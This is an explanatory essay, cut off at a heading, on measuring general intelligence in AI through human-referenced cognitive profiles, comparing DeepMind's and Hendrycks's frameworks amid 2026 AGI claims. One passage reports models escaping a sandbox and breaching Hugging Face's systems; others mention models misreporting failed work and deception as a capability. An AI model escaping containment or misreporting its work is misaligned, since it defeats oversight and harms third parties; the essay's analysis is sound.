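# Evaluating General Intelligence in AI Beyond Human-Referenced Cognitive Profiles

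## What human-referenced profiles are and what is asked of them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with broad abilities at or above human level. People disagree about the exact definition and about how to establish that a system has reached it. One group of proposals uses methods from human intelligence testing. Evaluators give the system a series of tests, each aimed at one mental ability such as memory or reasoning. The results form a cognitive profile, which has a separate score for each ability instead of a single total. The profile is human-referenced because evaluators compare the system's scores with those of people who took the same or similar tests.

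### The claims of September 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model designed to work directly inside a user's software. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that he thought OpenAI had reached AGI and left readers to decide whether they agreed (Constantin, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (press coverage quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026).

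Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). That interest is a reason to want evidence for his claim, though it does not make the claim false. In March Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company, but he did not mention that benchmark in his September post, as Roytburg noted in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026).

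The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, responded on 10 September. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web gives a slightly different account, in which Brockman relied on OpenAI's phrase, systems "generally smarter than humans", but that phrase comes with no procedure for checking whether a system meets it. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans the phrase meant, at what tasks, and with what tools.

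The AGI Society then compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. The earliest is Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. Among the newest is a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, who would treat success on eight as strong evidence of generality. The Society concluded that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted, and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions.

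The claim has academic defenders as well. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that by reasonable standards generally intelligent machines already exist, once comparisons are fair and free of bias toward the human form of intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises their case. Whether the claim holds depends largely on how AGI is defined. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of adaptability, defines it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that did most paid work well, but only after practising each job on millions of examples, would meet OpenAI's definition but not ARC Prize's.

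### Benchmarks, baselines and held-out tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, where a system has to operate a computer. These scores don't show that Astra is better at mathematics than at using a computer, because one set of tasks may be harder than the other. Suppose typical adults scored 2% on the mathematics and 80% on the computer tasks. Astra would be far above human level on the mathematics and a little below it on the computer tasks.

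Evaluators call those imagined adult scores a human baseline, meaning the measured performance of a stated sample of people on a test. The baseline depends on who is in the sample and the conditions they work under. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind's framework (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the machine. For its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, ARC Prize recruited about 500 members of the public and took, for each level of each game, the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Leaving out the players who never finished makes that baseline more demanding than the performance of a typical participant. "Human level" can therefore mean rather different things on two benchmarks, even when both have careful baselines.

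A system may also have seen the answers during training. Developers train language models on enormous quantities of text, much of it from the public internet, and a published benchmark can easily end up in that text. Evaluators guard against this with held-out tests, whose items they keep private. Burnell and colleagues observe that many of the best existing benchmarks are fully public, which is one reason they consider those benchmarks insufficient.

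Scores also depend on the harness, the software that provides a model's tools, memory between steps and interface to the test. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another.

### From test scores to abilities

Psychologists infer abilities such as memory and reasoning, which they cannot observe directly, from the way scores on different tests rise and fall together across many people. They usually do this with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, that could explain these correlations.

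In the simplest version there is one factor, *g*, for general ability. A person's standardised score on test *i* is then

z_i = λ_i g + e_i

where λ_i, the loading, expresses how strongly the test depends on *g*, and e_i covers everything peculiar to that test, luck included. If the peculiar parts are unrelated to one another and to *g*, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56.

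Now suppose there are four tests, covering vocabulary, general knowledge, pattern puzzles and number series. The two knowledge tests correlate at 0.7, as do the two reasoning tests, and every mixed pair correlates at 0.4. One factor cannot produce these correlations. Under the formula, the product of the two 0.7s should equal the product of the 0.4s from two mixed pairs with no test in common, because each is the product of all four loadings. But the first product is 0.49 and the second is 0.16. An analyst would therefore posit two abilities, one for acquired knowledge and one for reasoning, and would explain the 0.4 correlations between mixed pairs by a general factor above both.

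Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, is a hierarchy of this sort on a much larger scale. *g* is at the top, with a layer of broad abilities below it and many narrow ones below those, such as induction, associative memory and spatial scanning. According to *A Definition of AGI* (2025), the theory has shaped nearly all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals. The paper, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, adapts such tests to AI and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100%. Psychologists still disagree about the status of *g*. Horn did not accept it as a real ability, and a factor is a summary of correlations, which several different mechanisms could produce.

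Applying the method to machines is also difficult because CHC theory describes how people differ from one another. For example, people with large vocabularies tend to be good at puzzles, but this pattern may not hold among AI systems, which differ from people in how they learn and what they store.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. A psychologist may test short-term memory by reading out a list of digits and asking for them in reverse. A language model given the same list as text usually still has the digits in its input when it answers, so it may score perfectly while using very little of the memory ability the test measures in people. Burnell and colleagues count weak construct validity among the main sources of uncertainty in any profile, along with poor tasks and random variation in a model's answers.

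### Why a profile improves on a single score

A single total score is tolerable for people because of the correlations behind *g*. Someone with a high overall score is probably fairly good at the separate abilities too. That inference is weak for AI systems, whose pattern of strengths and weaknesses researchers call "jagged". A system can surpass experts at one task and fail at another that people find easy. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was very confident that Astra fails at some trivial things an eight-year-old can do.

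Two systems can have the same average score but very different profiles. For example, if System A scores at the 60th percentile of the human sample on all ten abilities tested, and System B scores at the 90th on six and the 15th on four, both average 60. A may be able to do a job that draws on all ten abilities when B cannot, and only the profiles show this difference. B's profile also shows its developers which abilities need work. Burnell and colleagues, whose framework places a system on the human distribution for each of ten faculties, hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty will probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do.

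A profile also shows the breadth of a system's abilities separately from their level, whereas a single number combines the two. Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

One objection is that the jaggedness comes partly from how it is measured. Deni Ellis Béchard argues in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* that machines look uneven because people have made themselves the standard, and that people, with their small memories, would look uneven by another standard. The objection is sound, and it limits what a profile can establish. A machine may score low on an ability it doesn't need, and the profile leaves out abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues accept that both situations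 are likely, and offer their list of faculties as a starting point. Human performance is still a sensible reference for deciding whether a machine can take over work that people do now.

Even a perfect profile would cover only part of what such a person needs to know, because its scores measure what a system can do (its capability) and not what it tends to do (its propensity). A model may be able to write an accurate account of its own failed work and still usually report success. Burnell and colleagues consider propensities essential to deployment decisions but leave them out of their taxonomy. They add that tests of cognitive abilities cannot replace trials of the whole system in the setting where it will be used.

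### Three questions

To test whether a system can solve new problems, an evaluation has to use problems for which neither the training nor the instructions supply a method that works, so that the system has to find one. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, a player enters an abstract game without instructions and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Holding a question out of the training data is not enough, because a system that has practised ten thousand similar algebra questions can answer a private one with new numbers by a familiar method.

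One question is whether the system acts well when a situation is new and much is at stake, including whether it stops or asks when it should. Suppose an AI agent is told to free space on a hospital's servers, which will stop accepting new patient records within the hour. It finds a huge archive with no listed owner. Deleting it would complete the task but might destroy the only copy of thousands of scans, so alerting a technician would be much safer, though slower. A percentile is an awkward measure of such conduct because an agent could act better than most people would and still not act well enough when the harm is permanent.

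Evaluators can test whether a system's abilities last under pressure by using perturbations, which are deliberate changes in test conditions such as a delay, a rewording or the removal of a tool. They compare the system's performance under these changes with its own performance in ordinary conditions. Suppose one bookkeeping agent reconciles 90% of accounts correctly in ordinary conditions but 50% when its ledger software keeps timing out, while another falls only from 70% to 68%. The first would score higher in a profile made under ordinary conditions, but a firm with unreliable software should prefer the second because its ability lasts when the software fails.

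A system can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. A pocket calculator gives the same correct answer every time but cannot solve a new kind of problem. An agent that stops and calls a person whenever anything looks unfamiliar may behave impeccably in the hospital but never solve an unseen problem. A system that solves puzzles well but relies on its own notes may be unable to continue if a fault deletes them.

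A real incident suggests that an AI can be good at solving problems and still behave badly. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman described what the AI did to get out as "very creative". If the route was as new as that description implies, the models solved an unseen problem and failed in their conduct through the same actions.

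Abilities can be distinct and still correlate, as vocabulary and puzzle-solving do in people. If AI systems with strong profiles also tended to solve unseen problems, act well and hold up under pressure, a profile would carry useful information about all three without measuring any of them directly. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer depends first on how evaluators build the profiles and compute the scores.

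## How the profiles are built and scored

Google DeepMind and a group including Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, have each divided human cognition into ten parts. For each part, DeepMind proposes comparing an AI system's score with the distribution of human scores. Hendrycks's group instead sets pass marks and adds up the points for a total out of 100. The same system can get quite different results under the two methods.

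### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues, who wrote DeepMind's framework, call each part a faculty. Eight of the ten are basic:

- perception, the processing of sights, sounds and text
- generation, the production of speech, text, movements or computer actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, a system's knowledge of its own thinking and its control over it
- executive functions, which include planning, holding back a habitual response and switching between tasks

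The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composite faculties that combine several basic ones. To solve a problem, for example, a system has to represent it, retrieve relevant knowledge, break it into sub-goals, and plan and carry out the steps.

An appendix divides each faculty into narrower abilities. Metacognition includes confidence calibration, which is how accurately a system estimates its chance of being right. Working memory falls under executive functions rather than memory because it involves manipulating information as well as keeping it. The authors also separate learning from memory, although they admit that the two may be hard to tell apart in tests. A system that can recall old facts but cannot take in a correction has a learning problem, while one that takes in the correction but loses it a week later has a memory problem. A wrong answer after a week could come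 from either problem, so an evaluator would also have to test the system right after teaching it.

The taxonomy covers what a system accomplishes, not how it does so. A system that keeps facts in a file could in principle score as well on memory as one that stores them in its network. Text needs special treatment because people read with their eyes or fingers, while language models receive text directly as numerical codes. Burnell and colleagues say a system should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page.

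The tasks should meet five requirements. Each task should target a specific ability, so that a failure points to a definite weakness. The items should be held out, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. Difficulty should range from what people find easy to the limits of human ability, because AI systems sometimes fail the easy tasks. The format should also vary, since a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score for reasons unrelated to the ability.

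Few existing benchmarks meet all these requirements, and the paper describes large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The framework is a plan for measurement. Its three published profiles are of hypothetical systems, and its developers have not yet published a measured profile of a real model.

### From task scores to percentiles

Burnell and colleagues limit the human sample to adults who have finished upper secondary education because they are interested in real-world situations, which often require knowledge that people gain at school and later. A system at the 50th percentile of this sample would probably rank somewhat higher among all adults.

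The score for a faculty is the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. If 320 of 500 people do worse than the system on memory, it scores at the 64th percentile. With 500 randomly chosen people, the standard error is √(0.64 × 0.36 / 500), or about 2 percentage points, before allowing for variation in the system's answers. A three-point gap between two systems would therefore be weak evidence of a real difference. The paper calls for evaluators to report such uncertainty but does not set a sample size.

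They also leave open how to combine several tasks into one score per faculty, and the choice can change the result. Suppose an evaluator tests memory with two tasks. On recalling lists, people average 50 points with a standard deviation of 20. On recalling the order of events, they average 70 with a standard deviation of 5. A system scores 70 on the lists and 60 on the events. If the evaluator adds the points, the system gets 130, ten above the human average. If the evaluator first converts each score to standard deviations from the human average, the system is one above on the lists and two below on the events, so it is below average overall. If human scores follow a bell curve, the same results hold for the median person.

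Burnell and colleagues suggest item response theory as a more sophisticated option. In a common version, the chance that someone with ability θ answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker test-takers. The evaluator estimates all these quantities together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. This gives more influence to informative items, but it also assumes that an item's difficulty is the same for everyone. A model that solves the hardest items and misses some of the easiest violates the assumption, and a single θ would then describe it poorly.

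Percentiles also have a ceiling, so a system that beats all 500 people scores the same whether it beats the best of them narrowly or by a wide margin. The authors considered requiring a system to reach the sample maximum on every faculty, but preferred the 99th percentile because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

### Above the median on everything

Burnell and colleagues interpret three possible profiles. A system below the human median on one or more faculties "shows significant cognitive weaknesses" and will probably struggle in some real-world contexts. A system above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample and will probably do well in many contexts. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, though they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

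Very few people score above the median on all ten faculties, so a system that does is not equivalent to a slightly better than average person. Half the sample is above the median on any one faculty. If the faculties were independent, the share above the median on all ten would be (1/2)^10, or 1 person in 1,024.

Human abilities correlate positively, which raises the share of people who are above the median on all ten faculties. In a simple model, each person has a general ability G and ten separate ingredients e₁ to e₁₀, one for each faculty, all drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. The person's score on faculty i is G + e_i, so any two faculties correlate at 0.5 and the median score on each is zero. A person is above all ten medians exactly when every e_i is greater than −G. Because the bell curve is symmetric, −G has the same distribution as each e_i, so the chance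 that it is the lowest of the eleven values is 1 in 11.

Even with fairly strong correlations between faculties, 10 people in 11 fall below the median on at least one. Under the paper's description of the weakest profile, all of them would show significant cognitive weaknesses. The phrase about matching half of the sample also needs care, because the half that a system just above every median outscores on memory is not the same half it outscores on reasoning. In the model, only about 1 person in 11 scores below such a system on all ten faculties. Roughly 1 person in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile on every faculty, so a sample of a few thousand would probably contain nobody who did.

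A demanding standard may still be the right one. People specialise and depend on one another, but developers offer a general system for nearly any kind of work, so a weakness that a person can avoid by choosing a suitable job may matter for such a system. But scoring "above the human median on every faculty" requires unusual all-round ability, and a system can fail this standard while being as capable overall as most people.

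### The Kaggle contest

To fill the gaps in the available tests, DeepMind ran a contest with Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions. Burnell and colleagues announced it on 17 March 2026 with $200,000 in prizes. Entrants had until 16 April to build a benchmark in one of five tracks: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition. The best two entries in each track were to receive $10,000 each, and there were four grand prizes of $25,000.

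One entrant's account, *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), describes a benchmark for executive functions in which a model schedules employees' shifts. A program generates problems with 105 to 3,360 slots each, and optimisation software computes the best possible schedule. The model's schedule gets a score from 0 to 100 against that optimum. This design is useful because an evaluator can generate new problems whenever the old ones leak, and because a nearly optimal schedule earns nearly full marks.

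The mean score across all the models tested fell from 81.5 on small problems to 58.3 on medium and 28.6 on large ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average, 84.2, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 71.4. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came fourth with 63.1, behind Google's Gemma 4. But on large problems, Opus scored 47.6 and GPT-5.4 scored 31.2. A firm with thousands of shifts to fill would therefore rank Opus above GPT-5.4 despite its lower average, so even a score for one narrow ability can hide important differences.

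These scores compare a model with a perfect schedule, not with people. A score of 28.6 on 3,360 slots might be better than any unaided person could achieve, or worse than an experienced manager could achieve with a spreadsheet. DeepMind's method can't turn the score into a percentile without human results. The benchmark is intended to isolate planning, but it may not, because a model also has to produce a very long answer and could fail on the large problems because it loses track of where it is in the answer.

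DeepMind promised to announce the results on 1 June, but an official list of winners is hard to find. According to nocode.tech's opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, one of the grand prizes went to an entry that community members called "blatant AI slop". That is weak evidence about the quality of the winning benchmarks. An AI-written benchmark could still be good if its tasks isolate the intended ability and people and models took it under the same conditions.

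### Hendrycks's score out of 100

Hendrycks and his co-authors published *A Definition of AGI* in October 2025, five months before DeepMind's framework. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They score AI systems on ten domains based on the broad abilities of CHC theory, each worth 10% of the total. They divide each domain into narrower abilities with their own points. The table gives an example task for each domain, with the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

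| Domain (10 points each) | Example task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether a sandwich takes longer to make than bread takes to bake | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the battery's warranty period in a manual | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find the constant that makes an integral equal 1 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with few direct flights | 0 | 7 |
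| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user gave earlier that day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat shape that cannot fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
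| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Points are awarded for reaching pass marks. To get the two points for common sense, a system must exceed 85% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and 80% on a test of moral judgement, with no partial credit. A system that scores 86% and 81% gets both points, while one that scores 99% and 79% gets neither, despite its higher average. In science, a system can earn one point per subject, up to two, by getting the top mark in Advanced Placement exams. American secondary school pupils take these exams after college-level courses. According to the paper, the top mark is often at about the 80th percentile or better among those who sit the exam. Those pupils chose the subject, so they are a very different reference group from DeepMind's representative adults.

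Pass marks also cap the score in each domain. GPT-5 already has all ten points for mathematics, so later advances in mathematics cannot raise the total. The authors intend this because they want to measure breadth, without letting brilliance in one domain make up for incompetence in another. For the same reason, a score of 100% does not describe a typical person. The paper's stated way to earn just six of the points is to get a top mark in two sciences, two social sciences and two branches of history. The authors say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, which is more than having a college degree.

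Unlike DeepMind's method, this one lets evaluators bring in better tests as they appear, because Hendrycks and his co-authors specify tasks and mostly treat particular datasets as necessary but not sufficient evidence. They also advise rephrasing questions to catch a model that has memorised the answers. But much depends on the grader's judgement, and Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that two people could reasonably give the same model different totals.

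The domain scores are more informative than the totals. Of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, ten came from vision and hearing, because GPT-4 could not process images or sound. Another two came from working memory for images and combinations of images and sound, so 12 of the 30 points reflect new kinds of input and output. The seven points gained in reasoning are a different sort of improvement, but GPT-5 still got only half the points for induction and none for adaptation, which tests whether a system can work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on whether each attempt was right.

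GPT-5 scored zero on all three components of long-term memory storage: linking unrelated items, remembering the gist of a story or event, and recalling something word for word. The test questions are about earlier interactions, such as what happened at the end of a novel draft the user shared the day before. The paper calls this gap perhaps the most significant bottleneck. Developers work around it by giving the model a very long input with everything it might need, or by letting it search a database. The paper calls these workarounds "capability contortions" because a strength in one ability conceals a weakness in another. It describes the long inputs as expensive and inadequate for work that builds up over days or weeks.

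The line between an ability and a workaround is hard to draw. GPT-5 took the tests in a mode that sometimes writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. That also uses a strength in language to support another ability, yet the paper doesn't include it among its examples of contortions. DeepMind is neutral about mechanisms, so a system that reliably saved notes and consulted them the next day could do well on its memory faculty, while Hendrycks's group would probably regard the notes as a substitute for memory. DeepMind's approach is more relevant to a user who only wants the address back, but the stricter approach is better for predicting what happens when the notes are missing or too long to search.

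In August 2026 the project page for *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In October 2025 its authors thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. That year has passed, but without a score for a 2026 model, nobody can say how close the best systems came. Other benchmarks are a poor substitute. The AGI Society's comparison lists GPT-6 Astra at 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, but these benchmarks measure performance on whole tasks and don't give separate scores for memory or hearing. Some of GPT-5's low scores are probably too low for current models. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, for example, make it doubtful that a current model would score zero for adaptation.

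### Whether some abilities should count for more

Hendrycks and his co-authors weight the ten domains equally to favour breadth, and accept that other weights could be reasonable. Brett Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that equal weighting is itself a strong claim that all the domains matter equally. He imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage. It earns nine points for speed, as many as it would for scoring 90% on storage. But a slow system can still learn over time, while one that retains nothing cannot build on its experience.

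Reynolds would weight each domain by how central it is to intelligence. His formula is

w_i = λ g_i + (1 − λ) s_i

Here g_i is based on the domain's loading on the general factor *g* in human test data, and s_i is based on a judgement about how far other abilities depend on that domain. He expresses each as a share, so that the g_i values add up to 1 across the domains, and so do the s_i values. He sets λ between 0.6 and 0.9, so the human data always get more weight than the judgement.

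As an illustration, he gives reasoning 14%, general knowledge and mathematics 13% each, and reading and writing and working memory 12% each. Visual and auditory processing get 8% each, memory storage and memory retrieval 7% each, and speed 6%. Applied to GPT-5's results in the order of the table, these weights give

13(0.9) + 12(1) + 13(1) + 14(0.7) + 12(0.4) + 7(0) + 7(0.4) + 8(0.4) + 8(0.6) + 6(0.3) = 63.9

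GPT-5 therefore rises from 57% to 63.9%. The same calculation takes GPT-4 from 27% to 29.8%.

Reynolds complains that equal weights are too lenient on a system without lasting memory, but his own weights are even more lenient. They cut storage from 10% to 7%, so a system that scored zero on storage and was perfect at everything else would get 93% instead of 90%. His weights do reduce the reward for speed, from nine points to 5.4 in his example, but they also make auditory processing, which he calls peripheral, worth more than storage.

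Part of the explanation is that CHC theory treats storage and retrieval as one broad ability. Reynolds splits them and gives them a combined 14%, where equal weighting gave them 20%. The larger problem is that he relies on human correlations. A loading on *g* reflects how closely an ability varies with the others among people, nearly all of whom can form lasting memories, so it does not show what happens to a mind that can form none. The judgement term could correct for this, but the formula gives it little weight. Suppose storage's share of the loadings is 7%. To bring its weight back to 10%, its share of the judgement term would need to be 14.5% at λ = 0.6, and 37% at λ = 0.9.

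Reynolds presents the weights as a starting point for others to revise. He hopes to improve them through experiments that strengthen or degrade one component of an AI system and measure the effects elsewhere, which would be much better evidence than human correlations. In the meantime, he recommends publishing both the weighted and equally weighted totals. A difference of more than ten points would show that the weights matter for that system, while a difference of less than five would show that equal weighting did no harm. GPT-4 shows the weakness of this rule, because its two totals differ by only 2.8 points even though it scored zero in four of the ten domains.

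Changing the weights cannot fully solve the problem, because in any weighted sum a strength in one domain can make up for a weakness in another. To keep every system without memory storage below 50%, storage would need more than half of the total weight. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest component. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would be closer to that analogy than a sum, but it would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero and hide all the progress between them. The paper warns that a system with a total of 90% and nothing for storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and it recommends reporting the whole profile with the total. This is more useful than any of the weighting schemes because readers can see the zero.

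### What the profiles leave out

Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind list speed among the things their ten faculties do not cover. They point out that a self-driving car has to identify a hazard in time as well as correctly, and that a system that books a flight in a minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. They do not make speed a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want evaluators to measure it on every kind of task. Hendrycks's group gives speed a tenth of the total score. An accurate but very slow system could therefore lose up to ten points under Hendrycks's framework and still have a flawless profile under DeepMind's.

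Burnell and colleagues leave propensities out of the profile, including a system's willingness to take risks, its alignment with human values, its usual problem-solving strategies and its way of dealing with people. Some of the abilities in their taxonomy sound like good conduct, but a system can score high on them and still behave badly. For example, a system may have inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a habitual response, but fail to use it when it should. Social cognition includes deception and persuasion, which they say could count as harmful capabilities, so a system could improve its profile by becoming better at misleading people. The test of moral judgement in Hendrycks's scheme has a similar limit, since a system may know that people would condemn an action and take it anyway.

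The profiles leave out creativity for a different reason. Many researchers require a creative output to be both novel and of high quality, but people disagree about quality, especially when the work is unlike anything they have seen. Burnell and colleagues also note that novelty and quality may be features of intelligent behaviour in general. The profiles do include some of the processes that contribute to creativity, such as producing a wide variety of ideas. A profile may therefore show that a system can list fifty research ideas without showing whether any is worth pursuing.

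The frameworks also differ in how they treat the body and the senses. DeepMind includes controlling a body or robot under generation, while Hendrycks's group excludes motor skills and touch because it wants to measure the mind, not its sensors and actuators. DeepMind leaves touch and smell undeveloped in its first version, though it acknowledges that they could matter for a robot that cooks.

Finally, the profile does not include end-to-end tests, which are trials in a real setting that Burnell and colleagues regard as a complement to it. If an AI agent keeps mishandling insurance claims, a trial in the insurer's office would reveal the failures, and a cognitive profile might help explain them by identifying poor planning or poor memory. This explanation holds only if the weak faculty affects how well the agent handles claims. Burnell and colleagues give theoretical reasons to expect such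 links, for instance that a system unable to plan would struggle with long tasks, but they say researchers still have to demonstrate them empirically.

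## Whether a profile predicts success on new tasks

A test has predictive validity if its scores help predict performance on something other than the test. Short ability tests have considerable predictive validity for people, but the reasons may not apply to machines. Researchers therefore have to establish separately whether an AI system's profile predicts its performance on new tasks.

### Why a short test is informative about a person

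A person's test scores help predict success on new tasks partly because human abilities correlate. In the one-factor model described earlier, a test with a loading of 0.8 on *g* correlates at 0.56 with a new task that has a loading of 0.7. If an employer gives applicants this test and scores follow a bell curve, an applicant above the median on the test has about a 69% chance of being above the median on the task. The combined score on four such tests correlates with the task at 0.66, which raises the chance to about 73%. The tests also give the employer some information about every other task that depends on *g*.

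The other reason is that people share many basic abilities. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that employers look for the skills that distinguish candidates because they can assume every adult has the basic ones. An accountancy exam, for example, does not test whether a candidate will remember tomorrow what a client said today. It is unsafe to assume that machines have these basic skills, since GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics in Hendrycks's scheme but none for storing new memories.

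### Whether the abilities of AI systems correlate

Researchers have looked for correlations among AI abilities by treating each model as a test-taker. Ryan Burnell, later the first author of DeepMind's framework, and three colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). Three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, together explained much of the variation in scores. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). Scores on the tests correlated positively, as they do in people, and a general factor accounted for much of the pattern. Ilić and Gignac also found a narrower factor that combined knowledge with reading and writing.

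So there is some evidence for a machine counterpart of *g*, but the two studies found different factors within months of each other. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) argue that we should expect this instability because the population of AI models changes every few months, much faster than the human population. They found that a model's knowledge depends mostly on its size, while its reasoning improves greatly if developers train it to write out intermediate steps. In a sample of models that differ mainly in size, knowledge and reasoning would probably rise together. Adding small models trained to reason would weaken the correlation, even though none of the original models had changed.

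Factor analysis also cannot detect a weakness that all the models share. If none of the 591 models could remember yesterday's conversation, they would all score zero on a test of that ability, and a score that never varies cannot correlate with anything. The analysis could find a strong general factor and still miss a weakness that would make the models unsuitable for many jobs.

A more direct approach is to compare test scores with practical performance. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compares models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles with their ratings on LMArena, where users choose between two models' answers. Models that did better on the puzzles were not necessarily the ones users preferred, and puzzle scores also didn't match performance on science questions, extracting names from text, or coding. The evidence is presented in plots, which make it hard to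 judge how strong any correlation is. The paper also examines a puzzle test, not a profile of ten abilities, so its results are a stronger reason to avoid relying on one intelligence-style benchmark than to reject profiles.

### How a human test can mislead

A test that predicts well for people can also fail with a machine because the machine gets its answers differently. The most familiar cause is contamination, where the training data included the test questions or very similar ones. GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, answered 98.3% of the questions correctly on a benchmark drawn from the SAT, the American university admissions test. Zhou and colleagues attribute such near-perfect scores to contamination, because similar questions appear widely in books and online. They inferred this from ratings of how unusual the questions were, without searching the training data, so their suspicion is well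 founded but unproven.

A model can also compensate for an ability it lacks with one it has. Prunty and colleagues warn that a model may pass a test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, by matching it to similar stories in its training data. Tomer Ullman documented a case in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In the standard test, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label, but cannot see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that she would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, the model still answered chocolate. GPT-3.5's success on the original test did not predict how it would handle a small change, though newer models may well get the changed version right.

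The format of a test can make a score too high or too low. A system that guesses on four-option multiple-choice questions gets about a quarter of them right. Two of OpenAI's older models, Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, got only 10% and 16% of a large set of questions right. They had been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, and the preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models often repeated the question instead of answering it. Their scores therefore partly measure whether they recognized the questions as something to answer.

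Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind answer doubts about prediction by arguing that a system that lags behind people in even one of the ten faculties clearly cannot match the generality of human intelligence, whatever the weakness means in practice. This is sound if the test measures the faculty and if "lags behind" means a marked weakness, since most people are below the median on something. But the argument does not show that a system with a strong profile will succeed at a particular job, because the links between faculties and real-world performance are, by DeepMind's own account, still undemonstrated.

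### Rating the tasks as well as the system

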